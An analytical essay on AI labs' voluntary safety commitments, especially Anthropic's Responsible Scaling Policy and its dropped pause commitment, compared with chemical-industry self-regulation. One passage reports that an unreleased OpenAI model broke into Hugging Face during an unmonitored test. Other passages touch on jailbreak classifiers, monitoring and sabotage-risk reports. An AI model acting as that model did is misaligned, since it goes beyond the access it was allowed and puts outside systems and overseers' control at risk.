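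Meta built the comparison with rivals' models into the threshold itself. In the framework that SaferAI scored, Meta's strictest rule, a commitment to stop, applies only if a model "would uniquely enable execution of a threat scenario". If a rival's model already gives the same help, Meta's model does not meet that threshold, so the company can continue without needing an escape clause.

The argument for clauses like these is serious. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, has warned that fixed thresholds could put a careful lab at a disadvantage when competitors go ahead with weaker safeguards. If the dangerous ability is already on the market, one lab's restraint may prevent very little harm. But each relaxation changes the baseline for everyone else. If one lab weakens its filters because a rival has none, a third lab that measures itself against the other two has more room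 to do the same, and the risk accumulates even though each step adds little.

These clauses also make a pause commitment less informative. In a close race, a lab is rarely the only one with a dangerous ability for long. It will therefore probably be allowed to drop the commitment at about the time when pausing starts to put it at a disadvantage, and a lab that doesn't care about safety can sign expecting this.

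The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, describes the same drift in the newest edition of its *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades AI labs. One of the index's expert reviewers wrote that "all the developers" now excuse themselves from applying their frameworks strictly if competitors do not adopt similar practices. The institute concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause on their own.

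In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed having the option to slow down or pause, and Google DeepMind's chief executive said he would support a pause. All three want a pause only if well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stop at the same time on terms that can be verified. A lab could take that position because it sincerely thinks pausing alone would be futile, or because it never wants to stop and expects no such agreement.

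### Promises to the White House

An older set of promises gives better evidence of how companies behave. In July 2023, two months before Anthropic published the first framework, seven companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House on matters such as testing, security and public reporting. Eight more companies signed in September 2023, and Apple signed in July 2024. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, checked what all sixteen had done by the end of 2024.

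The researchers split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the White House's own words, and searched the companies' publications for evidence on each. Two of them separately scored all 480 company-indicator pairs and agreed on about three quarters. The whole team settled the rest. A company earned a point only if it had published evidence, so a zero could mean that it had done nothing or that it had acted without publishing evidence.

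The sixteen companies averaged 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%, while Apple scored 13%. All sixteen had reported what their models can do, which also serves as marketing. All sixteen also belonged to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute, a government body, and this counted as joining a forum for sharing information. The commitment to label AI-generated audio and images had the highest average, 92%, but half of the companies make no such models and passed by default. The other half averaged 84%.

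The worst-kept commitment was to protect model weights, where companies averaged 17% and eleven scored zero. (The paper also gives an average of 22.9%, but only 17% fits its scores for individual companies.) The commitment to pay outsiders who find flaws averaged 34%, with eight companies at zero. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had arranged to share non-public information with the government, by giving the AI Safety Institute access to their models. They were also the only ones that had tested for every danger on the White House's list.

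Companies generally kept the promises they had commercial reasons to keep, and did worse on those that cost money or gave outsiders access. Their security scores may be unfairly low, because publishing the details of a defence can weaken it. They don't have that excuse for rewards to outsiders, which attract nobody unless advertised.

The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69.0%, against 44.6% for those that signed in September. The White House secured the commitments in batches, so the signing date may reflect which companies it approached first more than which were most serious. Some commitments also suited the first group better, since protecting model weights means little to a company that hardly develops models. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group scored higher because its business was closer to what the commitments described.

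Inflection AI signed in July but scored 37%, below the average of the September group. The other six early signatories took the top six places, and all were members of the Frontier Model Forum, the association of leading developers, by the end of 2024. Forum membership therefore predicts a company's score better than its signing date. The study does not show how much the companies would have done without the commitments. Wang and colleagues recommend that signatories publish a report after six months, partly so that outsiders can see what has changed.

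### Missing frameworks and missing reports

The Seoul promise to publish a framework is easier to check. Meta published its framework on 3 February 2025, a week before the deadline set by the French summit. xAI had only a draft that month and finished it in August. Stelling and colleagues count six signatories that have published no framework, among them 01.AI and MiniMax. Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai) still had none in mid-2026, according to the Future of Life Institute.

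Companies have also failed to publish reports on particular models. In July 2025 xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, a document that describes a model and its test results, although its draft framework from February had promised to share such results. The draft had also set specific capability thresholds, which Grok 4 exceeded on cyberattack tests. xAI removed the thresholds from the final version, which it published in August. The company could reply that the draft was not binding, but the sequence closely resembles the earlier example, in which a lab easily avoids keeping a promise by rewriting its policy first.

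Google released Gemini 2.5 in 2025 before publishing a safety report on it. This did not breach Google DeepMind's framework, which does not promise to publish test results, but Google had told the White House in 2023 that it would report publicly on safety. xAI promised more, so outsiders can more easily catch it in a breach. Counting broken promises would therefore favour the labs with the vaguest frameworks.

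Openness can make a lab look worse in a similar way. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that outside testing "was only completed after some period of broad internal use". This reflects badly on OpenAI because a dangerous model can do harm inside the company before anyone else gets access to it. But no other company disclosed how its outside tests related to internal use, and some may have done no better.

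### Better texts and better conduct

The *AI Safety Index* assesses more than the text of companies' frameworks. For the July 2026 edition, seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, including their testing, research, governance and record of harm, using evidence gathered up to 3 June. Anthropic scored highest, with 2.66 on a scale from 0 to 4.3, a C+.

Judging by the grades, whether a company signed the Seoul commitments reveals very little about it. Z.ai and Mistral signed but published no framework, and they scored 0.88 and 0.33. Alibaba and DeepSeek, which never signed and have no framework either, scored 0.87 and 0.47. Companies that have published a framework tend to get better grades, but xAI has one and scored 0.65, below Z.ai and Alibaba.

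The table compares labs' scores for the wording of their frameworks with three measures of what the labs do. The first two columns of figures come from SaferAI and the White House study. The third comes from AI Lab Watch (2025), a scorecard by the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman that covers testing, security, safety research and planning. The last comes from the *AI Safety Index*. The table leaves out G42, Magic and Naver, which only SaferAI scored.

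| Lab | Wording of framework | White House commitments, end of 2024 | Wider practice, July 2025 | Wider practice, July 2026 (0 to 4.3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 80% | 27% | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | 33% | 83% | 17% | 2.28 |
| Meta | 21% | 67% | 5% | 1.32 |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 77% | 21% | 2.01 |
| Microsoft | 18% | 73% | 3% | – |
| Amazon | 18% | 67% | – | – |
| xAI | 16% | – | 3% | 0.65 |
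| NVIDIA | 16% | 50% | – | – |
| Cohere | 8% | 43% | – | – |

Companies with better frameworks also tend to behave better. For the eight companies in both the SaferAI and White House studies, the rank correlation is 0.86, where 1 would mean an identical order. However, the studies are not independent, because Wang and colleagues counted safety frameworks among their evidence and both teams gave credit for what companies publish. A large company with a good policy department will do well in both, regardless of its internal practices.

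Judged by their frameworks alone, Google DeepMind and Meta look nearly equal. Their scores for wording differ by one point, yet AI Lab Watch gave Google DeepMind four times Meta's score. Stelling and colleagues attribute such differences to their study's narrower focus. Meta explains more explicitly how its models might cause harm, while Google DeepMind hedges more but does more of the safety research that the broader ratings count.

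The index calls for some caution because the institute cannot check companies' statements and takes them as true. It also gives credit for answering its survey and for endorsing a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe, so the grades partly measure agreement with the institute. Its experts may also reward detail more than commitment. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) gave Anthropic's safety framework a C+ in December. Seven months later the institute raised the grade to a B-, although Anthropic had given up its pause commitment in between and one reviewer thought the retreat had damaged frameworks throughout the industry.

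Comparing a company's policy with its own conduct avoids some of these problems, because its size and wealth are held constant. The institute's reviewers compared companies' whistleblowing policies with their treatment of critics and found mismatches at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba. The mismatch was greatest at Meta, whose policy scored reasonably well even though the company was enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, a contract that forbids someone to criticise it.

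Of the twelve labs, only Anthropic promises not to impose such agreements in a way that could stop current or former staff from raising safety concerns. This promise comes close to meeting Spence's condition, because a lab gives up much more by making it if its staff have something bad to report. It applies from the first day rather than at some distant threshold, and the people it protects would notice a breach. It is weaker evidence if staff have other reasons to stay quiet, such as shares in the company.

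Safety research is also hard to fake, because it takes up scientists' time and other researchers can read the results. AI Lab Watch scored Anthropic 68% for its contribution to this research, Google DeepMind 56%, OpenAI 37%, Meta 28% and xAI 0%. These scores vary much more than the frameworks do. But research also attracts talented staff and can make models more reliable, so a rich lab might pay for it without caring much about catastrophes. No lab scored above 5% on preparing for the most serious security threats, which is expensive and brings less obvious rewards.

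OpenAI provides the clearest recent example of a lab giving up computing power and training time for safety measures. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power needed for the work it covers. OpenAI now requires this monitoring for all reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and error, on its most capable models. It also paused such training for about two weeks and put its largest run on hold. Few labs would do all this just to make a good impression, but a lab indifferent to safety might have done the same in OpenAI's position. OpenAI imposed the monitoring after one of its unreleased models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test that nobody was monitoring in this way, and it had a sale of shares ahead.

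## What did Anthropic's policy show, from its first use to the end of the pause commitment?

Anthropic's policy is the most informative single case because the company followed it when that was difficult and later gave up its best-known promise. In May 2025, Anthropic put safeguards in place that took a lot of work and inconvenienced some customers. Nine months later, it dropped that promise, the pause commitment.

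### The safeguards of May 2025

Anthropic sorted its safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, which were stricter for more dangerous models. It designed ASL-3 mainly for models that could help people of modest means and expertise make chemical or biological weapons. ASL-3 had a deployment standard, to keep users from misusing a model, and a security standard, to keep anyone from stealing its weights. In 2023, Anthropic left ASL-4 and higher levels largely undefined, and hoped to define them once it knew more about what such models could do.

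The company activated ASL-3 when it could no longer make a good case that the risk from these weapons was low. The main new defence was a set of classifiers, separate AI models that check what users ask and what Claude answers. According to a plan Anthropic published in October 2024, the classifiers would score an answer while Claude was writing it. Slower, more thorough checks would follow, and staff would retrain the classifiers when somebody found a new jailbreak. Customers with a legitimate need could apply for looser filters.

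Karnofsky, who had joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 to work on the policy, argues in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic's models would not have become this hard to jailbreak without a policy very like it. Researchers prioritised the classifiers largely because the policy called for them, but the work also required help from departments that had other work to do. Engineers had to build the classifiers into each product and keep their running costs low. Other staff had to answer customers whose harmless questions had been blocked, and decide who deserved an exemption. Partners that sold Claude on their own platforms had to run the same classifiers. Karnofsky thinks that without a publicly declared goal, only some of these people would have cooperated and the defences would have been weak.

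He also describes a smaller effect that lasted longer. Anthropic wrote a report for its board and the public on how it met the standard. When staff later proposed loosening a filter, colleagues often objected that "we'll have to explain why in our next update on that report".

This is good evidence that the policy changed what Anthropic did, although it comes from someone who helped to run it. It is weaker evidence that the change made anyone safer. Karnofsky himself is unsure whether the goal deserved all the effort. A critic who replied to his post estimated that someone could still jailbreak any model with about ten hours' work, which would be a small delay for somebody building a biological weapon, though the critic admitted to having thought about the question for only about five hours. Anthropic says that meeting the standard put a reasonable burden on its operations. The company had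 therefore shown that it would accept a moderate burden, but it was not yet clear how it would respond to a heavy one.

### A narrower security standard

The security half of ASL-3 is harder to interpret because Anthropic made it less demanding on 14 May 2025, shortly before activating the standard. Previously, the standard required protection against all insiders except "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning very skilled staff whom a government had recruited or coerced. The new version excluded all sophisticated insiders, so Anthropic was no longer promising to stop a skilled employee acting alone from stealing the model weights.

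Anthropic says in the changelog of its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) that the danger at this level comes from large numbers of people using a model without safeguards. It adds that a jailbreak that works on every question is more likely to cause this than theft of the model's weights, which few employees could carry out. The argument is reasonable but incomplete, because a thief could publish the weights and so also give large numbers of people a model without safeguards.

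Karnofsky's account makes it hard to call the timing either an innocent correction or a plain retreat. He recalls that staff disagreed about what the standard required. Some believed it required protection against skilled employees with authorised access, which he calls an unrealistic goal in the time available. Others thought it required less, and he thinks Anthropic probably met that lower standard even without the measure it had worked on hardest, a limit on how fast data can leave its systems. He worries that the focus on protecting the weights drew effort away from many small, dull improvements that would have made the company more secure overall.

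Anthropic had adjusted its rules to its practice once before. In October 2024 it reviewed its first year under the policy and disclosed four lapses. It had finished one round of tests three days late and replaced some of the specified tests without first amending the policy. Some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, and the tests in one area were not designed to establish the sixfold safety margin. Anthropic judged that these lapses had created minimal risk at most. The new version of the policy extended the time between tests from three months to six and dropped the fixed margin.

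Outsiders would probably never have found most of these lapses, so the disclosure counts in Anthropic's favour. Anthropic also had sensible reasons for its remedies, since rushing tests makes them worse and nobody knew how to measure a sixfold margin. But a company that can amend a rule it has failed to meet will find sensible reasons to do so more easily than one that needs someone else's approval.

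### What version 3.0 changed

In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic still promised not to train or release a model that could cause a catastrophe until it had safeguards that kept the risks acceptable. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, omitted that commitment. The policy remained voluntary because Anthropic meets its legal duties through a separate document.

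Anthropic now keeps two lists, one of what it plans to do regardless of what its competitors do, and one of what it thinks every frontier lab should do. The table gives shortened forms of both lists from version 3.4.

| If a model can... | Anthropic plans to... | Every frontier lab should... |
|---|---|---|
| help people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons | keep its ASL-3 protections or better | make a strong argument that its model does not make individuals or small teams much more dangerous |
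| replace the rare experts needed to develop new weapons of this kind | extend protections of the same strength to more uses, and advise governments on detection | make the same argument for well-funded teams, probably with security against state-level thieves |
| sabotage important work while people rely on it heavily | report on its abilities, its behaviour and how the company monitors it | make a strong argument that it will not do so in ways that raise the odds of a catastrophe |
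| automate AI research or speed it up dramatically | try unusual security projects, log all critical development work and publish reviewed reports | show that neither state-backed users, nor its own chief executive, nor the model itself could use it to cause a catastrophe |

The biggest difference is in security. The fourth level on the think tank RAND's security scale is meant to protect model weights from theft by states. Anthropic had previously presented this kind of security as a requirement for going further. It now recommends roughly that level to the whole industry but does not promise to reach it alone.

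Anthropic replaced the old promises with a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals with target dates. It calls the goals ambitious but achievable, and says it will try not to lower one simply because it cannot meet it. In February 2026, for example, it set a goal of finding jailbreaks at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders for finding flaws. It had only moderate confidence that it would succeed by the deadline of 1 January 2027. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), it met the goal on 6 October, after comparing its automated system with bounties it had run since April. Anthropic set the goal, ran the comparison and judged the result itself, so outsiders can see that it worked on the problem but have to trust its account of how well it did.

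The company also has to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers the models it has released and any internal models that pose significantly more risk than those already reported on. In the report, Anthropic must estimate the risk that remains after safeguards and explain why the benefits justify going ahead. If it justifies a decision largely by the dangers that other labs' models already pose, the report needs approval from both its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that appoints some of the board's members. An outside review is compulsory only if a model crosses the threshold for AI research and the public version of the report leaves out so much that a reader could not judge the conclusions.

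These reports contain far more than the old policy required. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) bases its argument about misalignment, the danger that a model pursues goals its makers did not intend, on eight numbered claims. It also sets out ways the argument could fail and includes a review by Claude.

Version 3.0 also removed some thresholds. The old policy had one for a model that could do all the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. If a model crossed it, the company had to publish a case explaining how it had dealt with the risk of misaligned models. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic said that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed this threshold, but that ruling it out was becoming increasingly difficult and more subjective than it would like. Two weeks later, Version 3.0 removed the threshold and left only a much higher one for AI research. However, Anthropic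 had also published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 on 10 February, so it had already done much of the work that crossing the threshold would have required.

### From an emergency exit to the normal route

The pause commitment had been losing force before 2026 through changes to its escape clause. The 2023 version applied only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue actor being about to cause a global catastrophe. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, describes how the second version widened the clause in October 2024. Anthropic could now lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections. In that case, it promised to press the United States government to act. This was a much more ordinary event than the emergency in the 2023 version, and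 in a close race it might happen with every new generation of models.

As Williams and Freund point out, version 3.0 then reversed the starting point. Under the second version, Anthropic began with strong safeguards and could weaken them if competitors had weaker ones. Now it begins with weaker commitments and strengthens them if competitors strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead. The two arrangements might produce the same safeguards in the end, but to relax its standards under the old policy, Anthropic had to take a step that others could notice and question, whereas now it can stay at the lower standard by doing nothing.

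An appendix sets out when the stricter commitments apply. Anthropic will delay if it is about to have a model that crosses the AI research threshold and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it. The delay will last until Anthropic can make a strong argument that the risk is contained. Anthropic will also delay if it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument and it cannot match them. If a single competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic promises a significant effort to do so, but not a delay.

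Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether these conditions hold, and they may seldom hold. Amodei has written that the leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart, which is hardly a clear lead. And the promise to match careful competitors no longer applies if even one competitor is careless.

### Why Karnofsky wanted the change

Karnofsky had pushed for the new version since February 2025, three months before Anthropic activated ASL-3. His main argument is that the old policy made it harder for Anthropic to be honest about its models. Anthropic decides for itself whether a model has crossed a threshold, and crossing one of the highest would have forced it to pause or slow down. That would have greatly harmed the company and, in his view, done the public little good. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models lacked the dangerous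 abilities and that safeguards were on track. He does not think that Anthropic made unreasonable judgments.

Invented numbers can show how the pressure works. Suppose a lab would lose 25 units if outsiders discovered that it had not reported a model crossing a threshold. If it has to pause when it reports a crossing, and would lose 20 units by pausing, it does best to stay silent until it is more than 80% sure. If it would lose only 2 units by reporting, it does best to report once it is more than 8% sure. Few people would make this calculation deliberately. But the tests are ambiguous, and staff who have to decide how much evidence is enough will find it easier to ask for more when the answer could stop the company's work.

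The argument is persuasive, and it applies to any lab that judges its own test results. But it does not by itself favour dropping the pause, because Anthropic could have kept that commitment and let somebody else decide when a model had reached the threshold for it. Karnofsky explains why Anthropic did not commit to early outside review. An unfair verdict could do great damage if it concerned secret evidence that Anthropic could not discuss in public. Suitable reviewers were also scarce, because many Anthropic employees have friends in AI safety organisations and might become their donors, while government agencies would probably not want to comment publicly on one company. He concedes that the policy should ideally have required review earlier, and that it did not do so partly for lack of time.

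Karnofsky's other arguments concern what a pause could achieve. He says the highest safeguards were out of reach. RAND describes its fifth security level, meant to stop the most capable states, as currently impossible, and Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance of crossing the relevant thresholds within two years. Preparing for ASL-4 therefore felt to him like a choice between long shots and ordinary improvements. He thinks goals motivate people best when they are ambitious but achievable, and compares this to a runner who does better by chasing a personal record than a world record.

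Karnofsky also doubts that a pause would persuade anyone. In 2023 he imagined that a lab would cross a clear line and could then show the world that its models were dangerous. Instead, Anthropic could not show that the risk was low or that it was high. More than nine months after it activated ASL-3, and after a large randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence of high risk. Karnofsky expects this uncertainty to last a long time. He thinks a lab that paused during it would look alarmist, and some competitors would see the pause as a chance to catch up.

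### The people who had believed the promise

The critic who doubted the jailbreak defences had a larger complaint, that the new version of the policy was a meaningful breach of a promise. On more than a dozen occasions, the critic wrote, Anthropic employees had described the policy as binding the company, comparing it to Ulysses, who had himself tied to the mast so that he could not steer towards the Sirens. They had contrasted it with vaguer assurances and invited outsiders to hold Anthropic to its thresholds. The critic did not accuse Karnofsky personally, because his comments had seemed clear and consistent.

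Others added that people had taken jobs because of the commitment. Karnofsky said there was probably some truth in this, but that he had seen surprisingly few specifics about who had promised what to whom. An employee whom the critic had quoted said his words had been taken out of context. He said he had meant that the text was clear about when Anthropic would pause, not that the text could never change.

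That defence leads to the most serious objection. Critics argued that if a company can rewrite its conditions whenever it likes, a pause depends on whether its leaders still want one, and the commitment adds nothing. Changes did need the board's approval. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* quotes a rule, already in the 2024 version, under which the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes and the board decides after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Nobody outside Anthropic could have refused them. Karnofsky also points out that his revision took a year of hard work, so in practice Anthropic could not change the policy at any time. A year's delay is a real obstacle, but it protects only against sudden changes of mind.

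The critic had also predicted the outcome. They wrote that for years they had told Anthropic staff that no lab could protect its weights against states, and that the company would change its requirements before it had to meet them. Staff had replied that the critic lacked expertise in security. Karnofsky writes that he too had thought such protection unachievable if powerful AI came soon, but he supported the goal because he hoped companies would start work on it and eventually "figure something out". An attentive reader in 2023 could therefore have known, as some did, that the hardest promise was unlikely to survive, but others trusted the people who told them it would.

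Williams and Freund take a middle position. They first reacted rather negatively, mainly because they thought Anthropic was more likely to release models with unacceptable risks without the pause commitment. A pause would have been a credible warning, they argue, and people will not be alarmed in the same way if Anthropic reports that the danger is too high but goes ahead anyway. They became more positive as they studied the new policy. They had never thought a pause likely, the escape clause had always made it conditional, and Anthropic had not lowered any protection already in place. They also preferred that Anthropic be honest about its limits rather than make a promise it would not keep.

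They still thought that Anthropic could have promised more without giving up much. It could have committed to minimum staffing or spending for its Roadmap goals, or required its board to approve the release of very capable models. Both commitments would fit Karnofsky's standard of ambitious but achievable goals, and neither would have depended on competitors. They also noted that if only regulation can solve the problem, as Anthropic argues, the company should campaign harder for stronger laws than it had so far.

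### A threshold crossed without a pause

Anthropic revised the policy four more times in 2026. In April it clarified that it could still pause whenever it thought best, and gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. In May it redefined the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons. In July it began to require a public notice of every redaction in a Risk Report, but it also narrowed access to the full text from all regular staff to at least 200 employees. Anthropic still listed the July version, 3.4, as current on 2 December.

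The AI research threshold changed most. By July, it would be crossed if a model replaced Anthropic's whole research staff at a competitive cost, or if the company observed or expected a doubling in the rate of AI progress, plausibly because of AI's contribution. Doubling means fitting two normal years of progress into one, so if a normal year multiplies the effective scale of models by 9, a doubled year multiplies it by 81. Anthropic decided that steady or slowing progress would not count, even if progress would have been far slower without AI's help, because it wanted the threshold to capture the start of self-accelerating progress.

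The threshold mattered by August, when Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Brinsa (2026) compares this statement with the private version of the report, which METR was allowed to read. In that version, Anthropic's central estimate was just under two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the leading indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models had been low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

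On 10 November Anthropic announced in the prospectus for its public share offering that it had met the threshold, according to Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*. It based the decision on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress. A document dated the day before said that its newest released model had probably not reached the threshold by itself. Zinner points out that both statements can be true.

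Karnofsky had predicted that Anthropic would find it easier to be honest once a crossing no longer meant a pause, and the November announcement fits his prediction. Under the old policy, he says, a similar finding would have required Anthropic to pause or slow down. Under the new policy, it required no delay unless the company had a clear lead or all its rivals could show that their models were safe. The August report fits less well, because its public version was worded more confidently than the private one even though no pause depended on it. A lab also has other reasons to play down a crossing, such as avoiding bad publicity, and to admit one, such as the risk that investors will sue over a misleading statement in a prospectus.

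Outside review has developed faster than the policy required. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed its publication, though it removed nothing. METR had much more access for its November work and the right to say when Anthropic had redacted something. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Outsiders now get a second opinion on Anthropic's judgement, but they cannot check much of the reasoning behind it.

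Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic then slowed down anyway, delaying the training of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure its weights and improve its alignment work. The company also decided to wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it to improve the abilities of later ones. Eadicicco (2026) adds in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models. Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the delay, and called six weeks very substantial in such a close race.

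The delay is fairly good evidence of what Anthropic's leaders wanted, because the policy no longer demanded a pause and the company was not simply avoiding the embarrassment of breaking a promise. The evidence is weaker because the account comes from Amodei, in an essay promoting new legislation, less than two weeks after the company's shares began trading. The company also chose the length of the delay. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argues that labs have to go more slowly, but still calls a halt to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

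### Three ways to read the record

Perhaps the pause commitment was empty from the start. If so, we would expect Anthropic to have followed its policy while that was easy and changed it when compliance was about to become harder. Much of the record fits. The company narrowed its security standard just before it had to meet it, removed a threshold two weeks after saying it was hard to rule out that a model had crossed it, and gave up the pause before any model triggered one. It also benefited from its policies early. Amodei writes that many recruits joined because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. Anthropic could keep these recruits after it withdrew the commitment.

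But the idea that the promise was empty does not explain the pressure Karnofsky felt. If people at Anthropic had believed that, they would have had much less to fear from reporting that a model had crossed a threshold. The idea also does not explain why so many departments worked on classifiers that made the product slightly worse for some customers.

Another possibility is that Anthropic meant what it said and circumstances changed. If so, we would expect the revision to have come soon after a new event that upset its plans. The political climate did change. Anthropic published the first policy when strict regulation looked more likely than it has at any time since, and it had hoped that governments would help with the hardest safeguards. Yet Karnofsky says that the poor prospects for regulation were not new by 2026 and were not the main reason for the revision. METR had already discussed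 the danger of reckless competitors in 2023. Anthropic also stated in the new policy that the situation it feared, in which careful labs stop and careless ones set the pace, had not yet arisen.

The policy may instead have been an incomplete contract. Economists use this term for an agreement that leaves gaps because nobody can foresee every situation, so the parties have to renegotiate when they reach a gap. If so, we would expect the well-defined parts to last, the vague parts to cause trouble when they came due, and new obligations to replace the ones given up. All three happened. Anthropic kept ASL-3, which it had defined in detail, but abandoned ASL-4, which it had left vague, and took on Risk Reports and a Roadmap in exchange.

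This reading fits the policy as a whole best, with one large reservation. A renegotiation needs another party who can refuse, and Anthropic changed the terms on its own. The employees, recruits and outsiders who had relied on the old terms had no vote on the new ones. Those who had counted on the pause were in much the same position as if it had been an empty promise, even if its writers were sincere.

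Karnofsky explains why outsiders could learn so little from the pause commitment. He writes that a company that had made it only to look good would probably abandon it once it clearly began to hurt the company. Anthropic, which he considers sincere, abandoned it slightly earlier. An outsider who saw only the promise and its withdrawal could not have told Anthropic from such a company. Anthropic differed in its work on classifiers, its long public explanation and its later delay, none of which anyone could have learned from the promise itself.

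### Whether other labs followed

Anthropic hoped its policy would start a race to the top, and at first it had some success. Some labs published frameworks and later built classifiers against biological weapons similar to Anthropic's ASL-3 classifiers. Williams and Freund feared that other labs would use version 3.0 as an excuse to weaken their promises without copying its new reports.

Version 3.0 is hard to blame for the general retreat from promises to pause unilaterally, because OpenAI and Google DeepMind had both made allowances for competitors in their frameworks by September 2025. Anthropic had added its own such clause before either of them, in October 2024, so its influence may have begun earlier than most critics assumed. OpenAI also still had a rule of the older kind, and followed it when it slowed the release of Astra in August 2026, six months after Anthropic had given up its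 own.

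## In other industries, did joining a voluntary programme show who was serious?

A dozen AI labs with three years of history are too few to settle how much a voluntary promise reveals about the company that makes it. Older industries have had voluntary programmes for decades, some with hundreds of members and a public record of what each member did after joining. Researchers who compare members with non-members have to separate the selection effect from the effect of joining. A selection effect is a difference that existed before anyone joined, for example because cleaner companies were keener to sign up. The effect of joining is whatever the programme then changed. That effect is enough for someone who only wants less pollution, but membership shows which companies are serious only if there is also a selection effect, with serious companies more likely to join.

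### Responsible Care

An accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984 and damaged the whole chemical industry's reputation. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14%. In 1989 its American trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, launched a programme called Responsible Care and made it a condition of membership. Nash finds that trade associations impose codes like this one in industries that the public considers unsafe or untrustworthy.

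Responsible Care had much in common with an AI safety framework. Its codes listed more than 100 management practices but set no limits on pollution. Each company chose its own targets and assessed its own progress, and its chief executive signed the result. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel members but never did.

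In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox tested whether members were cleaner. They used the Toxic Release Inventory, a federal register where plants must report their emissions, and weighted each chemical by how poisonous it is. They predicted each plant's emissions from its size and line of business, and counted it as dirty if it emitted more than predicted.

Dirtier companies were more likely to belong. The study's coefficients imply that an otherwise average company had about a 3% chance of being a member in 1990. The chance rose to about 5% if its plants were one standard deviation (a typical amount of variation) dirtier than similar plants, and to about 9% if it worked in branches of the industry that were dirtier by the same measure. Large and well-known companies also joined more often, probably because the industry's bad name hurt them most.

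King and Lenox suggest that membership worked as a kind of insurance. A company facing a lawsuit or a protest could point to the programme as proof that it followed accepted practice, and the worst polluters had the most use for such proof. King and Lenox also describe a "smoke screen", in which a common code hid differences between companies. Without it, companies would have responded to public pressure in different ways, which would have helped outsiders tell them apart.

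The programme did not make up for this by improving its members. After 1990, the yearly rate at which non-members cut their emissions rose by about 11 percentage points, while the rate for members rose by only about 2. When King and Lenox looked only at changes within each company, they could no longer be sure that members had done worse than non-members, but they still found no sign that members had done better.

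### Who joined, and what joining did

Dirty companies might have joined because they wanted help, and a simple comparison of members with non-members would then hide a real benefit. To get around this, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, looked for reasons to join that were unrelated to the plant they were measuring. If local regulators put pressure on a company's plant in New Jersey, for example, the whole company may join, including its plant in Louisiana. The pressure in New Jersey should not otherwise affect emissions in Louisiana, so any change there is more likely to come from membership.

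In a plain comparison that allowed for size, location and past pollution, members' plants emitted roughly 20% more toxic air pollution per worker than other plants. After the correction, the gap shrank to between 3% and 5%, too little to distinguish from zero, so most of the difference came from who had joined. Even at the most favourable end of the margin of error, membership reduced pollution by only 2%. The final version, published in 2013 with a larger sample, found that joining itself raised a plant's pollution by 15.9%, at a time when the average plant was cutting its pollution by 4% a year. A company might well ease off once membership has relieved the pressure on it.

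The same two economists got the opposite result for accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, estimated that joining prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants a year, a fall of 69%. A second method, which matched members' plants with similar non-members', gave a much smaller reduction of 0.66. The accidents were serious ones, each with at least one death or three people in hospital, according to a presentation by Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*

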